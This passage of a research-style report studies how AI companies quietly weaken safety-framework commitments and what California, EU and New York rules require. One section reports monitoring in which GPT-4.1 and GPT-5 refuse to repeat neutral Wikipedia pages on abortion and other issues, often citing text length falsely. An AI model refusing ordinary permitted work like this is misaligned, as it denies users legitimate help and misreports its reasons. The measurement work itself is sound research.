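It is also smaller than an earlier collection that Open Terms Archive hosted, which covered 141 documents from 48 services. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, started the earlier collection in September 2023 to study how AI services responded to draft regulation. Volunteers took it over when the research project ended, and tracking stopped on 1 December 2025.

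Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) runs a much larger archive, the Transparency Hub, released in March. It contains more than 20,000 documents from over 300 technology and social media companies. Software finds and downloads updated policies, and AI checks the quality of each new copy. The documents are terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines, so the archive is more useful for tracking consumer rules than for tracking promises about dangerous models.

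METR and Zhu concentrate on safety frameworks. METR keeps a list of companies that have published one, with links and dates. It says that a listing is not an endorsement and that it wants to enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique". The list helps a tracker decide which documents to save, but a link to a company's current file won't show the wording of earlier versions.

Zhu's public collection fills much of that gap with dated files, their hashes and a record of where each one came from. If a company replaces a document, Zhu adds the new file and keeps the old one. Zhu also promises to record corrections in a public list of errors. Many of the older files survive only because the Internet Archive had saved them, but the Archive was not built to monitor AI companies and saves pages at irregular intervals.

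### What a model's refusals can reveal

A company can change what its models refuse to discuss without editing any public document. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that monitors the models' answers for such changes.

The team behind AI Watchman chose 421 social issues, mostly from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about them. Every two weeks, AI Watchman sends the pages to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to DeepSeek's chatbot, with the instruction "repeat after me". It counts an answer as a refusal if it contains an error code or a phrase such as "I can't comply with". Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal is more likely to be a reaction to the subject. The team uses the same version of each page every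 time, so edits to Wikipedia cannot affect the results.

AI Watchman confirmed OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less often. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The system also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no similar increase. The next day, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion was 20%, up from zero. GPT-4.1's rate for abortion pages reached 30% about a week later.

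The numbers behind these percentages are small. GPT-5's 20% represents two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Models can also respond differently to the same prompt, so the team ran some of the prompts another 100 times:

| Page | Explicit refusals in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | 100 |
| "Abortion" | 88, with evasive answers in the other 12 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | 75 |
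| "Skilled worker", an unrelated page for comparison | 0 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase. The extra runs show that the new refusals were not flukes, but they are weaker evidence about the earlier rate, because nobody had run the prompts 100 times before the increase. The regular checks had never recorded a refusal for "Anti-abortion movements," but they could have missed one. If a model refuses a page 75% of the time, a single try has a one in four chance of not showing a refusal.

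The cause is even harder to establish. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September, but the researchers say they can only speculate about a connection. OpenAI could have changed a rule, adjusted a filter or updated the model for an unrelated reason. Models' explanations are little help. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. One such refusal was for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, although the model repeated more than 380 longer pages.

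A sudden rise in refusals is a good reason for a reporter to question the company, but it does not prove that the company's policy changed. Tracking refusals also works only for rules that affect a model's answers, so it could not detect that a company had dropped a promise to let outsiders test its models or to consult its board.

### How reporters found the known cases

Reporters and researchers found the best-known changes in different ways. The Intercept already knew about OpenAI's ban on military uses and had asked the company about it the year before the change. Bloomberg and the Washington Post compared Google's principles with saved copies. Alnoor Ebrahim noticed a change while reviewing OpenAI's tax return. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked Anthropic's old promise to define ASL-4 when a new model made it relevant.

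The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed its White House commitments from its website, and news outlets picked up the story. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the deleted items included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias, while related commitments on AI-generated sexual images stayed up. The article dates the deletion only to "last week". People of Color in Tech covered it on 6 March 2025, probably a week or two after the deletion.

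The dates are firmer for five other changes:

| Change | Date of the edit | Report | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | Between 30 January and 4 February 2025 | Bloomberg and the Washington Post, 4 February 2025 | 0–5 |
| OpenAI's ban on military uses | 10 January 2024 | The Intercept, 12 January 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI's mission statement | 17 November 2025, when Sam Altman signed the return | Simon Willison, 13 February 2026 | 88 |
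| Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 | 15 October 2024 | Lovely, 22 May 2025 | 219 |
| Meta's deletion of "match or" | 28 March 2025 | Zhu, September 2026 | More than 520 |

The two changes reported fastest were both to short web pages and concerned the military use of AI, which reporters already followed. The slower reports concerned a tax return, a promise in a long policy and two words in a PDF. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the table leaves out any changes that nobody has found.

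Some of the delays also need caveats. OpenAI's tax return may have become public some time after Altman signed it, which would make the real delay shorter. Anthropic's changelog has linked to the first version of its policy since 1 November 2024, so outsiders could have compared the two texts much sooner. Someone may have noticed Meta's edit before Zhu did but not publicised it.

### Where detection fails

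Trackers cannot follow a document they do not know about. When the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin collected the terms of six AI chatbots, it followed the links on Microsoft's pages and missed the "Copilot Terms of Use" because none of the other pages linked to it. The document turned up in a web search. AIAL also found that only Google offered its terms as a PDF, and the PDF was incomplete. Mistral's terms were easy to save because they were on a single page. For the rest, the researchers had to find and archive each document by hand.

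A tracker's record also starts only when someone begins saving copies. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that runs a daily check of Australian government agencies' statements on their use of AI. Ben Swift started it in November 2025 while attending the launch of a government AI plan. Some of the statements had already been online for nine months, and the tracker has no record of that period.

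Some companies put documents behind portals that require visitors to register or request access. Zhu obtained one file from such a portal. Automated crawlers usually can't access these portals, so the Internet Archive is unlikely to have copies of the documents. If a company then withdraws a version that nobody saved, outsiders cannot recover the text, as with the three early versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic listed those versions in a changelog, but a company that publishes no changelog could withdraw a file without leaving any sign that it existed.

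Websites can also block the Internet Archive's crawlers. Archivarix's *Web Archive in 2026* reports that the New York Times has blocked them entirely and that the Guardian no longer lets them save articles, because publishers fear that AI companies will train models on the archived copies. Archivarix sells website restoration and is not a strong source. Its examples are newspapers, but an AI company could block the crawlers too.

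Readers in different countries may also see different texts. In January 2026, X changed its child protection rules, but trackers found the new version only in the UK, according to Open Terms Archive's *Memos* (2026). OpenAI has separate terms of use for Europe. A tracker's server in Bremen could therefore miss a change that applies only to Americans.

The most serious problem is probably that too few people read the changes. Open Terms Archive relies on contributors to explain important changes in short memos. One person wrote all six memos dated from 7 January to 3 February 2026. The memos covered Telegram, X, TikTok, Starlink, Bing and Shein, and none concerned an AI company's safety commitments. The project is also short of money. The French ambassador for digital affairs stopped supporting it in January 2026, and a donation page for it showed a balance of €903.67, though it has also received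 grants.

Even someone who reads a comparison can miss the important part. Bai's memo was meant to summarise OpenAI's January 2024 edit, but it left out the deleted ban on military uses. The deletion was easy to overlook because OpenAI had rewritten most of the page at the same time.

A company can also change what a commitment means in practice without editing it. In February 2026, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattacks, without the required safeguards. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report, where it wrote that a High model needs the extra safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz found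 no ambiguity in the framework, according to Gallagher. A tracker that compared versions of the framework would have missed OpenAI's interpretation, because it appeared in a different document.

### Can public shaming discourage specific promises?

Trackers hope that publicity will make companies more reluctant to weaken their promises, but it could also make them reluctant to promise anything that outsiders can check.

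After Lovely's article about Anthropic appeared, a forum user suggested that a watchdog group should run something like a "wall of shame" to deter companies from retreating from their promises. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, who was already tracking companies' commitments, replied that a wall of shame discourages "nontrivial, falsifiable" commitments. Stein-Perlman thought that a company that makes real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that makes none, but that a careful watchdog could make this clear.

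xAI's limit on dishonesty shows how the problem could arise. The Midas Project could accuse xAI of exceeding that limit, but it could hardly prove a breach of the vague statement that replaced it. There is no evidence that the criticism led to the change, but xAI is now harder to criticise on this point.

Another user suggested a table with a column for each company and a row for each thing AI companies ought to do. A cell would be black if the company had never promised to do it, orange if it had promised, and green if it was doing it. A company that made a promise would always look better than one that stayed silent. The Future of Life Institute's index has a similar advantage because the institute grades every company on the same subjects, and Anthropic still got the best grade for its safety framework after dropping its promise to pause.

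Stein-Perlman called the table progress but objected that almost all commitments are too weak or vague for it to show much, and that promises about the future are easy to make. A company can comply with a vague policy and still be unsafe, so Stein-Perlman would rather measure how well prepared a company is than whether it keeps its commitments.

The table also has no colour for a promise that a company has withdrawn. Turning the cell black again would make it look as though the company had never made the promise, hiding the kind of change that trackers exist to find. A fourth colour would show the withdrawal, but only companies that had made promises could receive it.

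## Is the silence deliberate?

A company's reason for weakening a commitment doesn't explain why it failed to mention the change. Anthropic argued in 2026 that it could not pause while careless competitors went ahead. That is a reason for dropping the pause commitment, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left the change out of its changelog when it first loosened the commitment in 2024.

Zhu considers two explanations from sociology. The first is structural secrecy, which Diane Vaughan used to explain why NASA went ahead with the fatal launch of the space shuttle Challenger. When an organisation divides its work among specialists, each part sees only some of the departures from the rules, and nobody sees what they add up to. People writing a changelog might likewise record the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. The second is decoupling, developed by John Meyer, Brian Rowan and Nils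 Brunsson, in which what an organisation shows outsiders differs from what it does. Such an organisation would advertise its improvements and keep quieter about what it had loosened.

A company might also time its revisions to release bad news when few people are watching. Or it might simplify a long text and unintentionally loosen a rule by losing details.

| Explanation | What the evidence should show |
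|---|---|
| Structural secrecy | Companies overlook strengthened commitments as often as weakened ones |
| Decoupling | Companies describe improvements more clearly than weakenings |
| Strategic timing | Weakenings come out on Fridays, during holidays or on days full of other news |
| Simplification | Commitments disappear where companies shorten the text or make it more general |

Strategic timing is the only one of these that has to be deliberate. Decoupling can happen without a plan, because the people who write a changelog may focus on the new parts out of pride.

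### Are weakenings harder to see?

Zhu's data partly support both sociological explanations. Companies omitted 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.74). But they described another 37% of weakenings only vaguely, compared with 22% of strengthenings.

Structural secrecy therefore explains the omissions better, while decoupling better explains the vague descriptions. Someone determined to hide a weakened commitment would probably not mention the change at all, although a vague entry lets the company say later that it disclosed the change.

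The evidence for decoupling also depends heavily on Google DeepMind. Across two revisions, it clearly identified none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without those revisions, by Zhu's counts, companies failed to identify 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings, so the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 6. Zhu found the same pattern in seven of the eight revisions, but in four of those seven the company had strengthened only two to four commitments.

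Companies failed to identify 62% of their new commitments, not much better than the 70% for weakenings. xAI told readers about none of its improvements. A company that was carefully managing its image would probably have pointed out more of its new commitments, because they are the easiest good news to advertise.

### Weakenings that companies announced

Companies probably don't have a general policy of concealing weakenings, since they announced some of the largest ones. Meta openly dropped its rule against releasing models that reach its High threshold. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave TIME an interview about dropping the pause commitment, and Futurism quotes him as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Axios reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. The work was still under way, so outsiders had time to save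 the old version.

A sceptic could reply that companies announce only the changes they cannot hide. Many people knew about Anthropic's pause commitment and would have noticed its absence. Meta's record seems to fit this view. A year before its candid changelog, Meta narrowed the scope of its framework by deleting two words from a PDF without telling anyone.

OpenAI's changelog of April 2025 fits the sceptic's view less well. OpenAI disclosed that it would give safety drills a lower priority, a change few readers would otherwise have noticed. It left out the new exemption for models derived from earlier ones, which was at least as important. A company hiding whatever it could would probably have left out both.

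Anthropic's redlines are also evidence against a policy of concealment, because they show every edit, including those that nobody outside the company was looking for. Anthropic did not publish one for its largest revision, but it had promised in October 2024 to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The version containing that promise broke it by loosening the pause commitment without listing the change. Still, Anthropic would have had little reason to make the promise if it planned to hide changes.

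### Did details get lost in a rewrite?

OpenAI first explained the deletion of its ban on military uses as simplification. The Intercept (2024) called the deletion an "unannounced redaction" within a major rewrite, which OpenAI said would make the page "more readable". A rewrite of that size can obscure a change even if nobody intended it to.

But OpenAI soon acknowledged that it had also wanted to allow national security projects, so someone at the company knew that the new text would permit work the old text seemed to forbid. This is the strongest evidence of deliberate silence in any known case, but it isn't proof. The person who wrote the changelog note may not have known about those projects, or may have been summarising the whole rewrite in one line.

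An accident is easier to believe in the case of the White House commitments that Anthropic removed from its website. Jack Clark wrote that "this isn't a change in substance" and that Anthropic was working on a fix, according to People of Color in Tech (2025). The article also describes the removal as unintentional, although Clark does not say so in the words it quotes. Anthropic had also renamed the page and now arranges its commitments by theme, and an entry can easily drop out during a reorganisation like that. Anthropic later restored the entry, but it might have done so either to correct an accident or in response to criticism.

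A company can also remove detail on purpose without meaning to weaken its commitments. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the October 2024 revision, criticised the company for replacing specific security measures with general standards. A reader replied that the new text was more specific about which attackers Anthropic had to guard against. The post's writer came to think that committing to particular measures in advance would waste resources.

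Simplification cannot explain a weakening that required new text. Someone at OpenAI had to write the footnote that exempts derived models, and someone at Anthropic had to write the paragraph that allows interim safeguards in place of a pause. Deletions were also a minority of weakenings. Of the 187 weakenings in revisions for which the company published an account, Zhu classes 31 as removals and 8 as relocations. The other 148 changed commitments that remained, though companies made some of those vaguer by shortening them.

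### Do companies choose quiet days?

Companies in other fields seem to time bad news. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2008) compared how share prices reacted to profit reports released on Fridays and on other weekdays. The immediate reaction was 15% weaker on Fridays and the delayed reaction was 70% stronger, which suggests investors were slower to take in the news. Trading volume around Friday announcements was also 8% lower.

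An earlier working paper, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, found that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to bring a negative surprise. This fits the idea that firms save bad news for days when fewer people are paying attention. But some of the muted reaction to Friday news may be due to the firms themselves, since those that announce on Friday evenings also get weaker reactions on other weekdays.

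In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018) compared daily records of attacks by both sides in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict with the content of evening news on the main American television networks. Israeli attacks were more likely when important events unrelated to the conflict dominated American news the next day, but only if those events were predictable. The pattern applied to attacks that risked civilian casualties and that Israel could postpone with little disadvantage. Their 2015 working paper found no such pattern for Palestinian attacks.

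These details make coincidence a poor explanation, because a planner can time an action around a scheduled event but not around a surprise. The FREE Policy Brief (2017) on the research also quotes direct testimony that the military scheduled helicopter operations after dark so that they could not "be photographed easily". Nobody has published anything comparable about the timing of an AI company's revisions.

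The dates of revisions to AI safety frameworks do not suggest a preference for Fridays. Zhu lists 19 revisions. Microsoft's is dated 1 February 2026, a Sunday, which is probably a placeholder for the month. Of the other 18, nine came out on a Tuesday and only one on a Friday. If companies chose weekdays at random, three or four would fall on a Friday on average, and the chance of one or none would be about one in ten.

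The revisions released at the quietest times mostly strengthened commitments or added new ones. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 on Friday, 17 April 2026, strengthening or adding 21 commitments and weakening six. xAI published a revision on 30 December 2025, when many reporters were probably on holiday, strengthening or adding eight commitments and weakening one. California's law on safety frameworks took effect two days later, which probably explains the date.

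Files that companies replaced without a new version number are a partial exception. Four of the nine replacements fell on Fridays, including Meta's on 28 March 2025, but the other three Friday replacements contained no material changes. Companies also have little reason to choose a quiet day for a change they don't announce.

Strategic timing can also mean choosing a busy day, so it is worth checking what else was happening when the best-known changes came out.

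| Change | Date | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deletes its ban on military uses | Wednesday, 10 January 2024 | OpenAI opens its store for custom chatbots |
| Google deletes its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Tuesday, 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes a new safety framework, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports its annual results |
| OpenAI publishes version 2 of its Preparedness Framework | Tuesday, 15 April 2025 | OpenAI releases its GPT-4.1 model the day before and its o3 model the day after |
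| Anthropic drops its general pause commitment | Tuesday, 24 February 2026 | Anthropic is in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models |

The timing of Google's change looks the most suspicious. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) appeared at 9:15 that morning and described new ways to deal with deceptive models. Demis Hassabis was among the leaders credited in Google DeepMind's announcement of the framework (2025), and he co-signed the post about the new principles that day. Favourable safety news could have drawn attention away from the deleted pledge. But an international AI summit was due to start in Paris the following week, which gave Google an ordinary reason to publish all its policy updates together. Bloomberg and the Washington Post reported the deletion the same day, so if Google meant to distract reporters, it failed.

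The other dates have ordinary explanations too. OpenAI needed rules for custom chatbots when it opened the store, and it had reason to update its safety framework before releasing a powerful new model. The Intercept, not OpenAI, chose the Friday when news of the deleted ban came out. The dispute with the Pentagon could have distracted people from Anthropic's revision, but it also meant that many reporters were already following the company.

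Four cases can't show whether the timing was deliberate, because anyone who looks for competing news will find some on almost any date. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, which covered the Pentagon dispute, also listed investments of $110 billion in OpenAI and $30 billion in Anthropic, and a new OpenAI model. A proper test would require defining a busy news day in advance and checking whether weakenings fall on such days more often than other revisions do. Durante and Zhuravskaya could do something similar because they had daily data. But AI companies have published only 19 labelled revisions of their frameworks, and most of those mix weakenings with improvements.

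### What staff have said

No current or former employee appears to have publicly explained how a company compiles its changelog. Steven Adler had already left OpenAI when he criticised its 2025 revision, and he described the result rather than how OpenAI compiled the changelog.

The closest thing to an inside account is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which Holden Karnofsky answered questions about how Anthropic had presented version 3.0. He wrote that the company had several audiences, many of whom would read only briefly, and that any approach would have given some of them the wrong message. The aim was an account that "accurately and fairly communicates what's important about the new RSP". He added in a footnote that people describe the changes differently because they had understood the original policy's goals differently.

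This supports structural secrecy, because authors who select what they consider important can honestly leave out a change that matters a great deal to someone else. Karnofsky also recalls that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about whether its ASL-3 security standard had to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model. When Anthropic later narrowed the range of insiders the standard covered, staff who had never thought it had to stop such employees could sincerely have seen the edit as a clarification.

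Outsiders can misread a text too. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* initially accused the company of treating a formal danger threshold as only a warning line when it tested an earlier model. It would have called this a lie, except that Anthropic staff "seemed to genuinely not understand" the complaint. An employee who had worked on the policy replied that the company was only using different terms. Another reader then compared the documents, found the wording confusing and concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, and the accusation was withdrawn.

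Karnofsky argues in the post that many people treat any loosening of a safety policy as dishonourable, which makes companies somewhat afraid to admit mistakes. The argument is self-serving as a defence of Anthropic's decision, but the incentive to keep quiet is real, because a company that announces a weakening invites criticism it might avoid by saying nothing.

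## Do the laws on safety frameworks require changes to be visible?

California law and the EU's code of practice both require AI companies to explain changes to their safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027. None of them requires a company to list each commitment it has changed, so it can comply with a general explanation and leave readers to find the individual changes.

### California's SB 53

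California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers". *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines these as companies that have used or plan to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it at least once a year.

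California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a company that makes "a material modification" to its safety framework to "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The act does not define "material", and it applies the word to changes in the framework as a whole, while Zhu's study judges each commitment separately. A company might decide that a small edit, such as deleting two words from a definition, is not a material modification and publish no justification. After a large rewrite, it might publish a single justification that mentions few of the commitments it changed. The act also does not require a company to mark the differences or keep the old version online, so readers may not have the text they need to check a justification.

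A separate rule bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. If a company loosened a threshold but announced that it had tightened it, the state could argue that the announcement broke this rule. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and vague words such as "sharpened" are easy to defend. It would probably be even harder to penalise a company for omitting a change from an account that does not claim to be complete.

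Only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher thinks this does little to deter such large companies, and notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million and dropped a requirement for audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

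The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is less of a problem for revisions than for most of the act, because anyone with the old and new frameworks can check whether a company published a justification, while outsiders cannot see whether it ran the tests it promised.

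xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 is an obvious one to check. Zhu found 44 material changes in it, 24 of them weakenings, and no account of any kind. xAI very probably meets both of the act's conditions for a large frontier developer. Unless it published a justification that Zhu did not find, it appears to have missed the deadline at the end of July. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and a court might read "material modification" more narrowly than Zhu reads "material change".

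### The EU code and New York's RAISE Act

The EU's rules on revising safety frameworks are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter applies to signatories that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. For "any update" to its framework, a signatory must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", a version number and the date.

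The Code has no exception for minor edits, so on a strict reading even a corrected surname needs a changelog entry. Meta's unannounced replacement of version 1.1 in March 2025 would clearly not have complied. But the Code does not specify how detailed the changelog must be, and a company could argue that "we have updated our approach to outside testing" describes how it changed the framework.

Signatories send the European AI Office, part of the Commission, the full text of each update within five business days of approving it internally. They have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards. It is unclear whether the summary must include the changelog. Zhu points out that the AI Office already receives everything it would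 need to calculate a silent revision rate for each signatory.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's powers to demand information or recall models were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). All the revisions in Zhu's study came before that date.

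New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026) in January, repeat California's sentence on revisions almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a duty to justify "any changes", but the amendments require a justification only for a "material modification".

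| | California | EU Code | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers above the computing and revenue limits | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Same limits as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| **Which changes** | "Material" ones, undefined | Any update | "Material" ones, undefined |
| **What the company must provide** | The new framework and a justification | The new framework and a changelog of how and why | The new framework and a justification |
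| **Deadline** | 30 days | Five business days after internal approval | 30 days |
| **Who sees it** | The public, with some redactions | The AI Office in full; the public may get a summary | The public, with some redactions |
| **Who enforces it** | The Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | The Commission, through the AI Act | The Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

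New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services that can add publication requirements. That office could probably require companies to list their changes without a new law.

A federal law could override both states' rules, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Gallagher reports that the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations called for overriding state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the government's stated goal as a national framework that could replace the states' laws. If Congress followed the March recommendations, American companies would lose their legal duty to justify revisions unless another law imposed one.

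### Promises outside these laws

SB 53 covers only frameworks for catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps create weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The rule on revisions would therefore almost certainly not apply to OpenAI's deletion of its ban on military uses, Google's deletion of its pledge on weapons, or a new mission statement.

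SB 53 creates a partial record of usage rules. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish any general restrictions on how the model may be used. A reader could compare the lists for two models and notice that a restriction was gone, but the act doesn't require the company to announce the removal.

SB 53 leaves other laws in force, including consumer protection laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

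Withdrawing a promise is not usually deceptive in itself, because the promise may have been true while it was in force. The legal risk is greater if the company was already breaking the promise, or if it keeps advertising the promise after dropping it. Suppose the invented company from earlier changes "we will have an outside laboratory test the model" to "we may", stops the tests and leaves "independently tested" on its sales page. The FTC could object to the sales page even if the change to the framework was lawful.

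The closest precedents concern privacy policies. In 2004, the FTC settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent and to notify them of material changes to its policy. It rented out the information anyway, then changed the policy to allow this and didn't notify customers. The FTC treated the missing notice as a separate deceptive practice. An AI company that promises a complete changelog and then leaves out a major change might face a similar argument.

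But Gateway's customers had handed over their data under the old terms. It would be much harder to show that someone subscribed to a chatbot because of who sat on a company's safety committee. Consumer law is therefore better suited to safety promises used in marketing than to obscure clauses in a framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could cover some of those clauses, because it applies whether or not they influenced a purchase.

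### Anthropic's two frameworks

When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of what the bill would require, and wrote that covered models would be "legally held to this standard". But on 19 December it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law and other regulations, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

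Anthropic said the voluntary policy sets out what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In the same post, it wrote that SB 53 ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". But that protection applies only in part to Anthropic's own commitments, because the company treats the more detailed ones as outside the law's scope.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, criticises Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to satisfy.

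There is a reasonable case for having a voluntary document alongside a legally enforceable one. If every lapse like Anthropic's three-day delay to a round of tests could bring a fine, a cautious company would promise only what it was certain to achieve. A voluntary document lets it aim higher, but outsiders then cannot count on the law to enforce the promises they care about most.

The arrangement made little difference to disclosure in February 2026, when Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy a general promise to pause. If SB 53 had covered that policy, Anthropic would have had to publish a justification within 30 days, but it published a long one the same day anyway. Legal coverage would have mattered more before the change, because Anthropic could then have faced a fine for breaking the promise.

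It is also unclear whether calling a safety policy voluntary exempts it from the law. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Responsible Scaling Policy fairly well. The Attorney General could argue that a policy that meets this definition is covered, whatever the company calls it. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could apply to claims about either document.

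In one respect the compliance framework goes further than SB 53. According to Zhu, Anthropic promises in it to publish a changelog as well as a justification within 30 days of any material update. The changelog lists four versions:

| Version | Date | Main change in Anthropic's changelog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | First version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised the risk tiers in all four categories and added tiers for harmful manipulation |
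| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised the thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research again, to match the voluntary policy |

None of these entries makes clear whether Anthropic raised or lowered a threshold. In June, for example, it revised the weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers could not check this against the first three versions, which were no longer on the portal when Zhu looked. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to keep them there. Outsiders can therefore trace changes to Anthropic's voluntary promises more easily than changes to the document it wrote to comply with the law.

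### Did companies disclose more after January 2026?

Zhu compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect, and found that companies did not become clearer about what they had changed.

| | Before 2026 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions with an account | 3 | 5 |
| Material changes | 153 | 239 |
| Not clearly identified | 92 (60%) | 160 (67%) |
| Not mentioned at all | 23% | 35% |

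This does not show that the law made disclosure worse. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods. After the law, Anthropic identified a smaller share of its changes, while Google DeepMind identified a larger share. The later group also includes Microsoft, Meta and Naver, which have no earlier revision for comparison.

With eight revisions, chance alone could easily produce the difference. Of the 56 ways to choose which three count as the earlier ones, 16 give a rise in the average rate at least as large as the actual one.

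The comparison also includes version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, which SB 53 may not cover and which was the largest revision after January 2026. Leaving it out hardly changes the result, since the other four revisions still have a combined rate of 67%. The figures again exclude xAI, which makes the later period look slightly better than it was.

Even a much larger sample might show no improvement, because a company can meet the duty in SB 53 without identifying more of its changes. The required justification only has to explain why the company revised its framework, as Anthropic did at length for version 3.0.

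### What would a list of changes look like?

Zhu proposes that companies should have to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft's vague entry from February 2026, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", shows how little this might add. Under Zhu's proposal, it would contain roughly the following:

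| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Commitment | To hold a discussion of how the framework may need to improve |
| Old wording | "Every six months" |
| New wording | "At least every twelve months" |
| Direction | Weaker, because Microsoft can wait twice as long |
| Reason | To align with regulatory obligations |

This could be said in one sentence: "We now review this framework at least every twelve months instead of every six (weaker), to align with regulatory obligations." That is 20 words, compared with nine in the original.

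The cost of writing a list of changes is therefore a fairly weak objection. At 20 words per change, a list of the 86 changes in Anthropic's version 3.0 would take about 1,700 words. Zhu counted more than 14,000 words in the account Anthropic published. Microsoft would need about 420 words to list its 21 changes, compared with the 291 it wrote. Most of the cost would probably come from lawyers, who would want to review every entry marked "weaker".

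Companies would also have to decide which changes are material. The three repeat runs in Zhu's study agreed closely on this, with an alpha of 0.92 to 0.94, and almost as closely on what had happened to each commitment. But the runs all followed the same written rules, and companies would be making this judgment with their own reputations at stake.

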